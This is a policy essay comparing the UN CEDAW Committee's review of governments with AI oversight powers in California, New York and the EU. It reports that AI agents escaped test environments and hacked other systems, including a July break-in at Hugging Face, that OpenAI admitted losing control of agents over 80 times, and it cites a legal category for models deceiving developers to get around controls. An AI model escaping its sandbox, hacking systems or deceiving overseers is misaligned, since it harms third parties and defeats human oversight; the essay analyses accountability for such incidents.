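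California Attorney General Bonta's investigation of OpenAI suggests that a company may disclose much more to an official who can demand answers than it does to the public. His office opened the investigation in September, and the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI at the end of that month. Xinhua reports that, according to the lawsuit, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of AI agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If that is correct, a researcher who relied on the company's publications would have missed about two thirds of the incidents.

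Even a subpoena may not produce a full answer. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports Bonta's allegation that OpenAI responded to his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications. OpenAI told Boone that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem and that the suit singled it out for a difficulty every major AI lab has identified. The CEDAW Committee cannot compel a government to produce documents, and an AI review body with no greater powers could expect to receive less than Bonta did.

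## What the Committee and AI regulators can do after a bad report

The CEDAW Committee can question government officials in public, publish its findings and ask later what the government has done in response. For States that have accepted the Optional Protocol, it can also decide complaints and open inquiries. It cannot fine a government, compel it to hand over documents or enter a country uninvited. Regulators in California and the European Union already have stronger powers over AI developers, and New York's take effect on 1 January 2027.

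### Questions in public

The UN webcasts the Committee's public meetings, so women's organisations can watch their own minister answer questions and spot a false answer immediately. But the government picks its delegation, and nobody testifies under oath. If a member asks how many rape cases ended in a conviction and the delegation describes a new law instead, she can object, and the Committee can criticise the missing figures in its findings. But she cannot summon another official or order the government to produce the figures.

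A dialogue is most useful when it produces a public promise, such as Kazakhstan's promise in October to make domestic violence a separate crime. Organisations in the country can quote it to their government long before the next review.

Public questioning would carry more legal risk for an AI developer. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A large developer whose executive misled a review body could face a penalty. Its lawyers would probably make its answers shorter and vaguer, so the rule would make public answers more reliable but perhaps less informative.

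### Whether concluding observations bind anyone

Article 21 of the Convention lets the Committee make "suggestions and general recommendations" after examining reports. Most international lawyers conclude from this wording that concluding observations do not bind governments. Some campaigners and a few scholars call them binding, usually because the Convention itself is. A State must end discrimination, but the Committee's advice on how to do so is an expert reading of that duty, and a government can give reasons for reading it differently.

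The International Court of Justice has treated the views of other UN committees similarly. In its 2010 judgment on Ahmadou Sadio Diallo, a Guinean businessman expelled from the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the court gave "great weight" to the Human Rights Committee's interpretation of the treaty on civil and political rights, while noting that it did not have to follow that interpretation. In a 2021 case between Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, it disagreed with the racial discrimination committee about the meaning of "national origin".

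A finding can matter in court even if it isn't a binding order. The same could be true for AI if a review body published its interpretation of an ambiguous safety framework. A judge would not have to accept that interpretation, but a developer that had read it and continued as before would find it harder to argue that it had misunderstood its own commitment.

### Follow-up and its grades

The Committee introduced its follow-up procedure in 2008. A rapporteur examines the State's response to the selected recommendations, and the Committee then sends the government a separate assessment of each one. It may find, for example, that the State has implemented a recommendation fully, partly or not at all, or that it sent too little information to tell. Separate assessments are more useful than one mark for the whole country, because a government cannot use progress on some recommendations to hide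 inaction on others.

Many governments miss the deadline. According to UN Geneva, only ten of the 22 governments on the Committee's list in February 2026 had replied. That figure covers one session, and some of the others may have replied since. Reminders seem to help. The Committee sent them to Costa Rica, Hungary and Mauritania after its previous session, and Costa Rica and Hungary had reported by February.

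When reminders fail, the Committee can do little except raise the matter at the next full review, perhaps eight years later. A follow-up procedure for AI would need deadlines of weeks or months because developers replace their models so often.

### Complaints from individual women

The Optional Protocol had 116 parties in February 2026, so women in the other 73 States that have joined the Convention cannot take a complaint to the Committee. If the Committee finds a violation, it recommends a remedy. The government must give the Committee's views "due consideration" and has a binding duty to reply in writing within six months, but few lawyers think it is legally bound to carry out the remedy.

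The Committee grades what governments do next. According to CEDAW's *Follow-up progress report on individual communications* (2025), an A means the government took satisfactory or largely satisfactory measures, and a B means it partially complied. A C means it replied but took no action, and a D, the lowest grade, means it sent no reply or acted against the Committee's views.

Russia received a C in the case of S.T., a woman whose husband had injured her and gone unpunished. The Committee found in her favour in February 2019. In June 2020 she asked the Russian labour ministry how to obtain the compensation and other measures the Committee had recommended. The ministry replied two months later that she could apply to the Committee. Russia continued to argue that her complaint was inadmissible and pointed to family support centres in Chechnya that she had not used. By 2025 she had received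 no compensation, and the follow-up report proposed closing the dialogue.

Canada's reply in another case was much fuller and shows how hard it can be to judge compliance. In February 2022 the Committee found that the rules for registering as a member of a First Nation discriminated against people whose Indigenous ancestry came through their mother's side. Canada admitted that earlier rules had discriminated but denied that those in force since 2019 did. It published the decision and reported that it had registered 36,252 newly eligible people and that extra staff had cut processing time from 18 months to eight. Most of this progress resulted from legislation that Canada had passed before the decision. The complainant told the Committee that his family had still received no remedy.

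Ángela González Carreño repeatedly reported her former husband's violence to the Spanish authorities, but they allowed him unsupervised visits with the couple's seven-year-old daughter, and he killed the girl during one in 2003. In 2014 the Committee found that Spain had violated the Convention and recommended compensation, which Spain refused to pay. In 2018 the Spanish Supreme Court held that the government had to give effect to the Committee's decision and awarded González Carreño €600,000. Spain's constitution and courts gave the decision this force, and S.T. had no comparable help in Russia.

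Complaints are also slow. The UN's treaty bodies registered 306 new complaints in 2025 and ended the year with 1,604 waiting for examination, according to HRTB (2026), a bulletin from the UN human rights office. The bodies were still following up 1,784 cases. These figures cover every treaty with a complaints procedure, and CEDAW accounts for only a small part. At its February session, the CEDAW Committee had eight complaints to consider.

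### Ciudad Juárez: the Committee's first inquiry

The Committee's closest equivalent to an investigation is an inquiry. To open one under article 8 of the Optional Protocol, it needs "reliable information indicating grave or systematic violations". Because violations need only be grave or systematic, a single very serious episode can qualify, as can a widespread practice that does less harm in each case. A State can opt out of the procedure when it joins the Protocol, as Bangladesh and Colombia did. The Committee conducts inquiries confidentially and may visit the country only if its government agrees.

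The Committee first used the power in Mexico, and its January 2005 report describes each step. In October 2002, the same year Mexico joined the Protocol, Equality Now in New York and Casa Amiga in Ciudad Juárez sent the Committee information about the abduction, rape and murder of women in and around Ciudad Juárez. The two organisations reported more than 200 killings since 1993. In January 2003 the Committee asked two of its members to examine the material, found it reliable and invited Mexico to respond. It opened the inquiry in July, and Mexico agreed to a visit.

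The two members spent just over a week in Mexico in October 2003. They met officials, organisations and the families of murdered women, who could say what had happened when they reported a daughter missing. The Committee concluded that Mexico had committed grave and systematic violations. It found that the authorities had treated the early murders as ordinary violence and left many unpunished. It called for proper investigations, action against negligent officials and faster searches for missing women. It sent Mexico these findings in January 2004 and published them a year later with the government's reply.

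While the inquiry was under way, Mexico appointed a federal commissioner for Ciudad Juárez and a special prosecutor. The timing suggests that outside attention helped, but Mexican families and the Inter-American human rights system were also pressing the government. The killings continued, and in its 2006 review the Committee was still criticising the lack of results. In 2009 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held Mexico responsible for failures in the cases of three young women found dead in a cotton field in the city. The Court drew on the Committee's inquiry report and issued orders that, unlike the Committee's recommendations, were binding on Mexico.

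Inquiries are rare. The Committee has published findings from at least nine, on Mexico, the Philippines, Canada, Kyrgyzstan, the United Kingdom, Mali, South Africa, Poland and Nigeria. The Mexico inquiry took 27 months from the first information received to publication, which is fast by comparison. Organisations requested the United Kingdom inquiry, on abortion in Northern Ireland, in December 2010, and the Committee published its findings in 2018. The report had an unusually direct effect in 2019, when the British Parliament passed a law requiring the government to carry out its recommendations in Northern Ireland.

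The Convention also lets governments, and only governments, seek a binding judgment. Under Article 29, one State can bring a dispute with another before the International Court of Justice if negotiation and arbitration fail, unless either State has entered a reservation to this provision. In September 2024 Australia, Canada, Germany and the Netherlands announced that they would start this process against Afghanistan.

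For AI, an inquiry power would be most valuable after an incident, when there is something specific to investigate. Requiring the developer's consent would be a serious weakness. Mexico let the Committee's members in, but a developer that expected a damaging result could refuse. The reviewer would then have no bereaved families to interview instead, because most of the witnesses would be the company's own staff.

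### What California can demand

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires large developers to publish a framework and a report on each new model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. They may redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but must describe what they removed and why, as far as they safely can. They must keep the full text for five years, so an investigator can ask for it later.

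Developers must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition covers:

- theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage
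- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

The list leaves out many serious events. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, they reached five customer datasets, according to Xinhua, but there is no sign that anyone was hurt or that the damage came near $1 billion. Only the last item could plausibly apply, and OpenAI could dispute nearly every part of it. Legislators narrowed some of the categories to incidents that result in harm, according to a California Assembly analysis. That was a poor choice for a law meant to give early warning, because a near miss is often the best warning available.

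The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. It applies to a large developer that fails to publish a required document, makes a prohibited misleading statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. Legislators reduced the maximum from $10 million during debate on the bill. Since a company counts as large only if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, the penalty for one violation is always less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

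### New York's law as it stands

New York's RAISE Act is now much closer to California's law than the bill that legislators passed in June 2025. That bill would have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The New York State Legislature has since repealed and replaced that text. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* now sets a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and a developer that breaks its own framework commits a violation.

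New York's law still requires more than California's in some respects. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and large developers must register with a new state office by 1 January. If the office accepts a federal reporting standard as equivalent, developers that use it must still send the state a copy of each incident report when they send it to the federal authorities. California's law does not include this condition.

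New York is only now hiring the people to enforce these rules. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported the office's first full-time appointment in September. The office opened its registration portal on 10 November, according to *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate unit to enforce the state's AI laws and investigate possible harms (*New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement*, StateScoop, 2026).

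Both states exempt incident reports from public records requests. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must give the Governor and the Legislature an anonymised, aggregated summary each year. Outside groups will be able to learn that incidents occurred, but not which companies had them.

### The European Commission's powers

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents and information from a provider. If these are not enough to judge whether the provider complies, or if the Commission needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. For the evaluation, it can require access to the model through the provider's software interface or to the source code. It can then require the provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or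 recall the model.

The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit for companies with a turnover above €500 million. At that turnover, the maximum is roughly fifteen times California's for a single violation, and the ratio rises with turnover. The Commission can also fine a provider that refuses access to a model or supplies misleading information. It does not have to win a lawsuit first, although the provider can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

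On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly this month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web had reported in October that some lawyers think such tests fall outside the AI Act, which exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market.

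That argument is stronger for a model that a company has never released. According to a letter to OpenAI published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), the July test involved both GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the European market, the Commission could argue that the exemption no longer covered it. If the lawyers' argument succeeds, the Commission would have strong powers over released models but little power over a company's experiments before release. California's law is clearer because it explicitly covers risks from a developer's internal use of its models.

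### Legal action after the Hugging Face break-in

Fifteen American state attorneys general, all Republicans, were the first to act. On 3 August they wrote to Sam Altman at OpenAI, asking the company to preserve eleven categories of material, including internal complaints about safeguards, and demanding that no employee suffer for reporting wrongdoing. They also asked OpenAI to stop all internal evaluations that prompt its models to attempt advanced cyberattacks until it could show it could run them safely.

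Like a set of concluding observations, the letter contained no orders. But its signatories can sue, and they warned that a court might punish the company for losing evidence. The request to stop testing was also questionable on its merits, because a developer that stops testing whether its models can carry out cyberattacks will know less about the danger when it releases them.

California's Rob Bonta, a Democrat, went further and sued in November. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, and failed to follow its own internal policies. California still has to prove these allegations. OpenAI told Boone that it takes misalignment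 seriously and will keep working with Bonta's office.

Bonta is using unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are far older and broader than SB 53. Neither law requires the state to show that the break-in met the definition of a critical safety incident. SB 53 could still play a role, because an unfair competition claim can rest on a breach of another statute.

The fines could be small, since California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted each of the 80 or so incidents in which OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents as one violation, the total would be about $400,000. It could be far higher if the court counted misleading statements by the number of people they reached. The court orders California wants matter more than the fines, because they would change how OpenAI operates and make it give up any profits from unlawful practices,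 neither of which a CEDAW finding can do.

Bonta had already obtained promises from OpenAI in 2025, when the company needed his cooperation to change its corporate structure because a charity controlled it. He announced in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025) that his office had secured concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized". Just over a year later, he accused the company of putting growth ahead of safety. If he is right, a promise made under legal pressure was no more reliable than a voluntary one until somebody checked it.

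At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over its chatbot's alleged effects on children and vulnerable adults. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) describes a private suit seeking a court order to halt further development at five leading companies. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project has made another complaint under SB 53, alleging that OpenAI did not publish risk assessments it had promised. No penalty has been announced under SB 53 in the eleven months it has been in force.

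State enforcement also depends on Congress. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so the draft federal bill that would override the state laws could remove these powers before a court has interpreted them.

### Where AI law already goes further

| Power | CEDAW Committee | California | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question the party in public | At every review | Only in court | No regular hearing |
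| Publish findings on each party | After every review | No duty to | No regular review |
| Demand documents | No | By subpoena | Yes |
| Examine the subject directly | Country visit, with consent | No power to test models in SB 53 | Can require access to a model |
| Fine | No | Up to $1 million per violation of SB 53, through a court | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Stop the conduct | No | Through a court order | Can require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model |

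The AI regulators have stronger enforcement powers than the Committee, but the Committee works more regularly and openly. It reviews governments even when they have done nothing unusual, and it publishes its views on each one by name. Bonta sued after an attack that was already international news, and he may never act against a developer that quietly lowers its standards.

### Whether findings need penalties

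Scholars have long argued about whether treaties need sanctions. In *The New Sovereignty* (1995), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes held that States mostly break treaties because the rules are ambiguous or the States lack the capacity to comply, so discussion and help work better than punishment. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that compliance often looks good because governments promise little more than they would have done anyway, and that promises to do substantially more need enforcement.

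There are good reasons for soft findings in AI. Experts do not agree on how much help with a biological weapon is too much, or on how to measure a model's autonomy. A fine for choosing the wrong threshold would punish a judgement that may have been reasonable at the time. If companies were fined for breaking their own frameworks, the easiest way to avoid a fine would also be to promise less, and most published frameworks are already vague about major decisions.

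Large AI developers do not lack capacity, however, so half of the Chayes argument does not apply to them. They also have a strong financial reason to ignore advice that would delay a product. The Committee's experience with follow-up is discouraging. More than half of the governments on its February list had not replied, and Russia received nothing worse than a grade of C for disregarding S.T.'s case. Bonta also complained that OpenAI gave thin answers even to his subpoenas.

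Regulators don't need a settled science of AI risk to decide whether a company published a report on time, told the truth in it, disclosed an incident, or gave an investigator the records the law required. Penalties for breaching those duties make sense now, and they should be large enough to matter to companies of this size. For disputed questions, such as where to set a danger threshold, a published finding with reasons is better than a fine because the developer can respond to it and the next reviewer can improve on it.

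A regulator could also publish its reading of an ambiguous rule, such as the one OpenAI and the Midas Project disputed, and give the developer thirty days to comply or openly amend the text. After that, it could fine the developer for any release that broke the clarified rule.

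## Whether reporting and review changes what governments do

The case for publishing findings without penalties depends on whether governments act on the findings. Researchers have argued about this for more than twenty years, partly because they have tested different things. Most tested whether governments behave differently after joining a human rights treaty. Far fewer tested the effect of reporting and review, the part of the system an AI review body would copy.

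### The selection problem

Researchers face a selection problem because governments decide for themselves whether to join a treaty and how seriously to report, and the reasons for those decisions may also explain what they do next. For example, a new government determined to improve women's rights might repeal discriminatory laws and also send the Committee a frank and punctual report. A researcher who compares it with a country that did neither will find that good reporting goes with better rights, even if the report changed nothing.

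Selection can also make a treaty look harmful. *Do human rights treaties work* (2013), a post on the political science blog The Monkey Cage, discusses the odd finding that states that sign human rights treaties are more likely to commit abuses. The political scientist Yonatan Lupu argued that this probably reflects which states sign rather than the treaties' effects. To separate the two, Lupu borrowed a method that scholars of the US Congress use to estimate legislators' political positions from their votes.

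Choosing at random which governments undergo review would be the cleanest way to measure its effect, but nobody has done this for CEDAW. Researchers instead use statistical controls, which adjust for measurable differences such as wealth, or matching, which compares countries that looked similar before the review. Neither method can fully account for unmeasured motives, such as a new minister's determination.

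### The case against the treaties

The best-known sceptical study, Hathaway's *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002), used data on 166 countries over nearly forty years to examine five areas of human rights law, including women's political representation. Countries that had ratified treaties generally had better practices than those that had not, but the ratifiers still often broke their obligations. When Hathaway controlled for other influences, ratification was quite often associated with worse practices than expected, except in full democracies.

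Hathaway's explanation was that joining a treaty also lets a government express support for rights. If nobody checks its conduct closely, it can get credit for that support without changing what it does. This is plausible, but the study relied on statistical controls, so it could not rule out that troubled countries were more eager to join. It also tested only the effect of membership, so a government that ratified and never reported counted the same as one that went through every review.

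Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argued more broadly in *The Twilight of Human Rights Law* (2014) that the treaties contain so many vaguely worded rights that a government can excuse neglecting one by pointing to its spending on another. He added that no institution can make the government choose differently. Where rights have improved, the cause may be economic growth or the spread of democracy. The complaint about vagueness also applies to AI safety frameworks, but it is a weak reason to abandon review, because a reviewer can ask for clearer wording.

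*Compliance or Camouflage?* (2019) examines the possibility that autocracies advance women's rights to make up for their lack of competitive elections, because these reforms threaten their hold on power less than competitive elections would. Women still benefit, but outsiders may press less for elections. An AI developer could do something similar by reporting at length on risks that are easy to control and briefly on those that might delay a product. A reviewer would therefore need to decide in advance which commitments matter most, and give a company little credit for exceeding the easy ones.

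### What joining CEDAW seems to change

In later studies, CEDAW has done better than most human rights treaties. Englehart and Miller (2014), in *CEDAW Effect*, found that the treaty had a positive effect on women's rights, which was strongest for political rights, somewhat weaker for social rights and absent for economic rights. They tested several rival explanations and found little support for them. This strengthens the finding, but it does not rule out explanations they did not consider or could not measure.

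Part of the difficulty is that women's rights are hard to measure. In *Breaking Barriers*, Gahagan criticises the economic rights scores that Englehart and Miller used. The scores combine the law and its enforcement in one number, rely heavily on US State Department reports that cover civil and political rights more closely, and begin only in 1981, when the treaty was already coming into force.

Gahagan used a narrower measure from the World Bank, which records whether the law restricts women's work, for example by letting a husband forbid his wife to take a job. The study covered 145 countries from 1978 to 2016. It matched each country that joined CEDAW with the three countries that had been most similar over the previous three years and had not yet joined, then subtracted the change in those three from the change in the country that joined. For example, in analyzing the informal economy,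 meaning legal work that people hide from the authorities, Gahagan compared Nepal, which ratified in 1991, with Mauritania, Côte d'Ivoire and Burundi.

About three years after ratification, countries that had joined were 6.5 percentage points more likely to have no such legal barriers. The informal economy also shrank by 0.43 percentage points of GDP, and Gahagan argues that women moved into formal jobs once the law allowed it. Ratifying the treaties on torture, civil and political rights, or economic and social rights had no significant effect on the informal economy, so a general enthusiasm for treaties does not seem to explain the result.

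The finding about laws is more persuasive than the one about jobs, because the figures for the informal economy come from an economic model and do not separate women from men. Reform-minded governments might have joined the treaty and changed the law in the same few years. Gahagan found that this did not explain the fall in informal work, but did not check whether it explained the legal changes, where it is most plausible.

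The result is also weak evidence about whether repeated review works. Many reports used to arrive years late, so few countries can have been through more than one review by the time the effect appeared. Preparing the first report, the publicity around joining, or a lawsuit that relied on the new treaty may have contributed to the effect.

Researchers also disagree about whether CEDAW's effectiveness depends on democracy. In a working paper covering 126 countries from 1981 to 2007, Cho found no significant effect of the treaty alone, but a positive effect on women's social rights in more democratic countries. The result held when Cho accounted for the possibility that better rights lead countries to commit to the treaty. In *Disaggregating the Human Rights Treaty Regime*, Cope and Creamer (2016) likewise concluded that the benefits depend on a country's level of democracy. But in *Democracy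 and Compliance with Human Rights Treaties*, Hill and Watson built a new measure of women's rights and found that the treaty's effectiveness did not depend on democracy.

This dispute matters for AI because companies do not face elections. If the treaty works only where women can vote out a government that ignores it, there is less reason to expect the same method to work on a company. If Hill and Watson are right, something other than voting must account for part of the effect, and it might also influence companies.

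### Studies of review itself

*The Dynamic Impact of Periodic Review on Women's Rights* (Creamer and Simmons, 2018) provides the most direct evidence on CEDAW's review process. Creamer and Simmons collected the history of each State's reports to the Committee and its reviews, and studied their cumulative effect on women's rights. Self-reporting had a positive effect that chance alone is unlikely to explain, though this does not mean the effect was large.

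Researchers read all 621 reports that States submitted from 1982 to 2014, according to *Assessing International Progress on Women's Rights*, a summary from the University of Pennsylvania's law school. They graded each report on whether the government admitted shortcomings, supplied separate data for women and men, and responded to the Committee's previous findings. They also found that richer and larger countries were more likely to report in any given year, and that countries that had ratified more of the main human rights treaties were slightly more likely to do so.

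Researchers can allow for those differences more easily if they know which governments report. Following countries over many years also helps, because researchers are then less likely to mistake a country's long-standing wealth and relative equality for an effect of reporting. But reforming governments are still hard to account for, because their laws and their reports improve at the same time and for the same reason.

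Creamer and Simmons therefore looked for signs that the process itself had prompted people to act. Between 2007 and 2014, outside organisations sent 1,026 shadow reports to accompany 182 State reports, an average of more than five each, and about a third came from domestic groups. Newspapers in fifteen Latin American countries discussed the reviews, though coverage varied widely between countries. Argentina's legislators often cited particular CEDAW provisions in the reforms that followed the country's 2002 review. Mexican legislators cited the treaty and the Committee's recommendations more than others in the region did, yet discrimination and violence persisted there during the first twenty years after ratification.

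Mexico's experience is a reason to be wary of counting mentions. The evidence on newspapers and legislators also comes from a region with its own human rights court, which was pressing governments in the same direction. This evidence shows that people noticed and used the reviews, but not how many of the reforms would have happened without them.

A different UN procedure, the Universal Periodic Review, comes much closer to an experiment. Other governments question each UN member about its whole human rights record, in an order the UN decided by lottery in September 2007. *International Monitoring and Domestic Accountability* (Schmidt 2025) uses the lottery to compare countries in the years when they were under review with countries in other years, from 2008 to 2020. Because chance set most of the dates, reforming governments could not choose to go first.

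| What a government did in a given year | Not under review | Under review |
|---|---|---|
| Began prosecuting officials for human rights abuses | 13.5% | 18.2% |
| Granted an amnesty to political opponents | 2.43% | 4.44% |
| Created a truth commission | 1.55% | 0.21% |

Reviews made governments more likely to put officials on trial and to free opponents, but less likely to set up a commission that might uncover more abuses. Respect for human rights did not measurably change, including on torture and political killings. Schmidt concludes that governments under scrutiny take visible steps to look compliant and avoid steps that could expose them.

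The lottery was not perfectly random, because membership of the UN Human Rights Council fixed the review year for 56 countries. Some of the results became less certain when Schmidt took this into account. The finding on truth commissions rests on very few cases, 28 in years without a review and one in a review year. A less cynical explanation for it is that countries may simply have done what others asked. In the first two rounds of reviews, governments mentioned truth commissions in only six comments but used words such as "prosecute" in 1,373.

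The effects appeared only in the year of the review. Some governments may have held a trial earlier to impress their questioners, which would mostly change its timing. The lottery also cannot show what would happen without reviews, because every country knew its turn would come. CEDAW's reviewers are independent experts who return to the same subject each time, and their influence may build more slowly.

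If AI developers responded in the same way, they would announce new safeguards shortly before a review and avoid internal investigations that might produce embarrassing records. A review body could check a few months later whether the new safeguards were still in use. It could also ask every company for the same investigations after an incident, so that a company could not protect itself by choosing not to investigate.

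### Counting the laws that followed

The CEDAW Index takes a simpler approach by tracking what governments did about each recommendation. Its pilot, published in 2026 as *Women's Rights and Gender Equality*, covers the most recent reviews of 117 countries between 1997 and 2020. The researchers found that governments had passed or amended 423 laws in response to recommendations about legislation, an implementation rate of 46%. The rate was 34% in countries with humanitarian crises and 53% elsewhere.

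These are respectable figures for a Committee that cannot order governments to act. Fourteen countries also acted on a recommendation they had at first failed to acknowledge. Nepal, for example, raised the maximum penalty for marital rape from six months to five years, and Angola made female genital mutilation a crime.

But the pilot has no comparison group. If the Committee recommends that a country pass a bill already before its parliament, the Index will count the new law as a success even if the review made no difference. Most of the information also comes from governments' own reports, although the finished Index will add the views of women's organisations. The researchers do not claim that the recommendations caused these laws or that the laws improved women's lives, and they note that many reforms lack money or consistent enforcement.

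The overall rate of 46% is lower than the rate for every income group, which ranged from 47% in low-income countries to 53% in high-income ones. An average cannot be lower than all the group rates it combines, so the overall and group figures must cover different sets of recommendations.

Implementation rates can be misleading. Afghanistan had fully carried out 63% of the Committee's recommendations and partly carried out another 21%, a better record than Australia's or New Zealand's. A country with many discriminatory laws has more of them to change, while one that has already made the easy reforms may be left with the hard ones. The pilot's data also end in 2020, a year before the Taliban returned to power, and the earlier government's good record did not protect Afghan women afterwards.

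Similarly, an AI developer that started with a poor safety framework could adopt most of a reviewer's recommendations and still have weaker protections than a competitor that adopted few. A reviewer should publish both the standard each company has reached and the share of recommendations the company has carried out. The reviewer should also record when a company later reverses a change, since a framework is easier to amend than a law.

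Language models could do some of this tracking, but the pilot suggests they would need close supervision. One model correctly classified the implementation of recommendations in about 92% of 36 cases. When a model had to find the relevant government actions in reports from countries it had not been tested on before, human checkers accepted only 35% or 42% of its answers, depending on the method. The test was strict and used models that were already old, so newer ones would probably do better.

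### How review might work on a company

In their 2019 article on self-reporting, Creamer and Simmons describe four ways it can improve human rights: socialisation of officials, learning and capacity building, domestic mobilisation, and the development of law. They document each across several treaties, which makes all four credible but does not show how much any one contributes. None was designed with companies in mind, so the comparison that follows is an analogy between fields.

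Through socialisation, officials who repeatedly defend their record before experts may come to accept the experts' standards. Safety staff at an AI company probably share many of those standards already, so reviewers need to persuade the executives who set release dates. The executive who approved a release should therefore answer questions about it in person. Even then, persuasion may not be enough while competitors race ahead, as Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause suggests.

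Learning looks more promising. A ministry that has to report on violence against women may begin to collect data on it, and a developer asked for a record of its safety decisions may begin to keep one. Although large developers know their own models better than any reviewer does, they know less about how their rivals test and protect theirs. A reviewer who saw every company's procedures could recommend the best ones without revealing whose they were.

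Domestic mobilisation is probably the most important way CEDAW changes what governments do, and the hardest to reproduce. Nussbaum (2016) argues in *Women's Progress and Women's Human Rights* that documents such as CEDAW have little direct impact but greatly help the women's movement by changing the language of debate and bringing women together across countries. The people this process mobilises are a government's own citizens, who can sue it and, in a democracy, vote against it.

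| What acts on a government | Nearest equivalent for an AI company | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Voters | Customers, employees and shareholders | Most people exposed to a severe accident belong to none of these groups |
| Courts | Courts applying AI, consumer or company law | They can enforce only duties that the law recognises |
| Legislature | The board and senior executives, who adopt the safety framework | They can weaken it without a public debate |
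| Ministries | Safety, security and legal teams | They work for the people whose decisions they check |

Employees have the most immediate power, because a developer cannot easily replace its leading researchers. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless it reinstated him, and he was back within days. But they used that power to overrule the board, which was responsible for supervising the company. Employees often own shares, so a finding that would delay a profitable product may divide them.

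Customers can leave a developer far more easily than citizens can leave a country, but most will choose a model for its price and performance. They have little reason to pay for protection against an accident that would mainly hurt other people. Large buyers such as hospitals, banks and governments are a partial exception, because they could refuse to buy from a developer that had ignored a reviewer's findings. Losing a few such contracts might influence a developer more than thousands of complaints would.

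The development of law needs the least adaptation for AI safety commitments. Gahagan gives an example from Nepal, where treaties took priority over conflicting domestic laws but many judges did not know what CEDAW required. In a 1994 case, judges cited social norms when they refused to give women equal property rights. The organisation Pro Public then challenged discriminatory laws in court and ran courses for judges. After taking part, the same judges ruled in women's favour in a case about recruitment at Royal Nepal Airlines.

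Similarly, state laws have already turned voluntary AI safety frameworks into legal duties. A review body's findings could give legislators evidence for new rules and help judges interpret existing ones. This route depends less on a company's goodwill than the other three do.

Competition affects all four. Countries compete for trade and investment, but a government rarely loses much of either by criminalising marital rape. A developer that delays a model for another month of tests, however, may lose customers to a rival that does not. Each company therefore has a reason to resist advice that applies to it alone, and to accept the same advice more readily if its competitors have to follow it. The reviewer should address expensive recommendations to every developer at once.

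### Self-reporting by companies in other industries

Pollution control offers better evidence about companies than any human rights treaty can. Under a US Environmental Protection Agency policy, a company that finds, reports and corrects its own violations can receive a reduced penalty. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that companies that reported violations and committed to policing themselves later improved their legal compliance and environmental performance.

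Companies chose whether to report, so selection is a problem here too. Short and Toffel's earlier article, *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), examined when companies' promises to regulate themselves led to real changes. Companies were more likely to keep their promises when regulators closely watched both them and their competitors, and when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of punishment. Companies with a poor record of obeying the law were less likely to follow through.

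The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had much less supervision. American companies joined it after a gas leak from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984. They promised to improve their environmental and safety practices. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox found that members reduced their pollution more slowly than other chemical companies. At the time, the programme required no independent checks and had no real penalties for members that broke their promises.

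Together, these studies suggest that self-reporting backed by regular inspection works better than either voluntary promises or punishment alone. They also suggest that reviewers should spend more time on developers that have misled them before, and give less weight to those developers' promises to improve. The comparison is imperfect because many of the dangers from an AI model are much harder to measure than chimney emissions.

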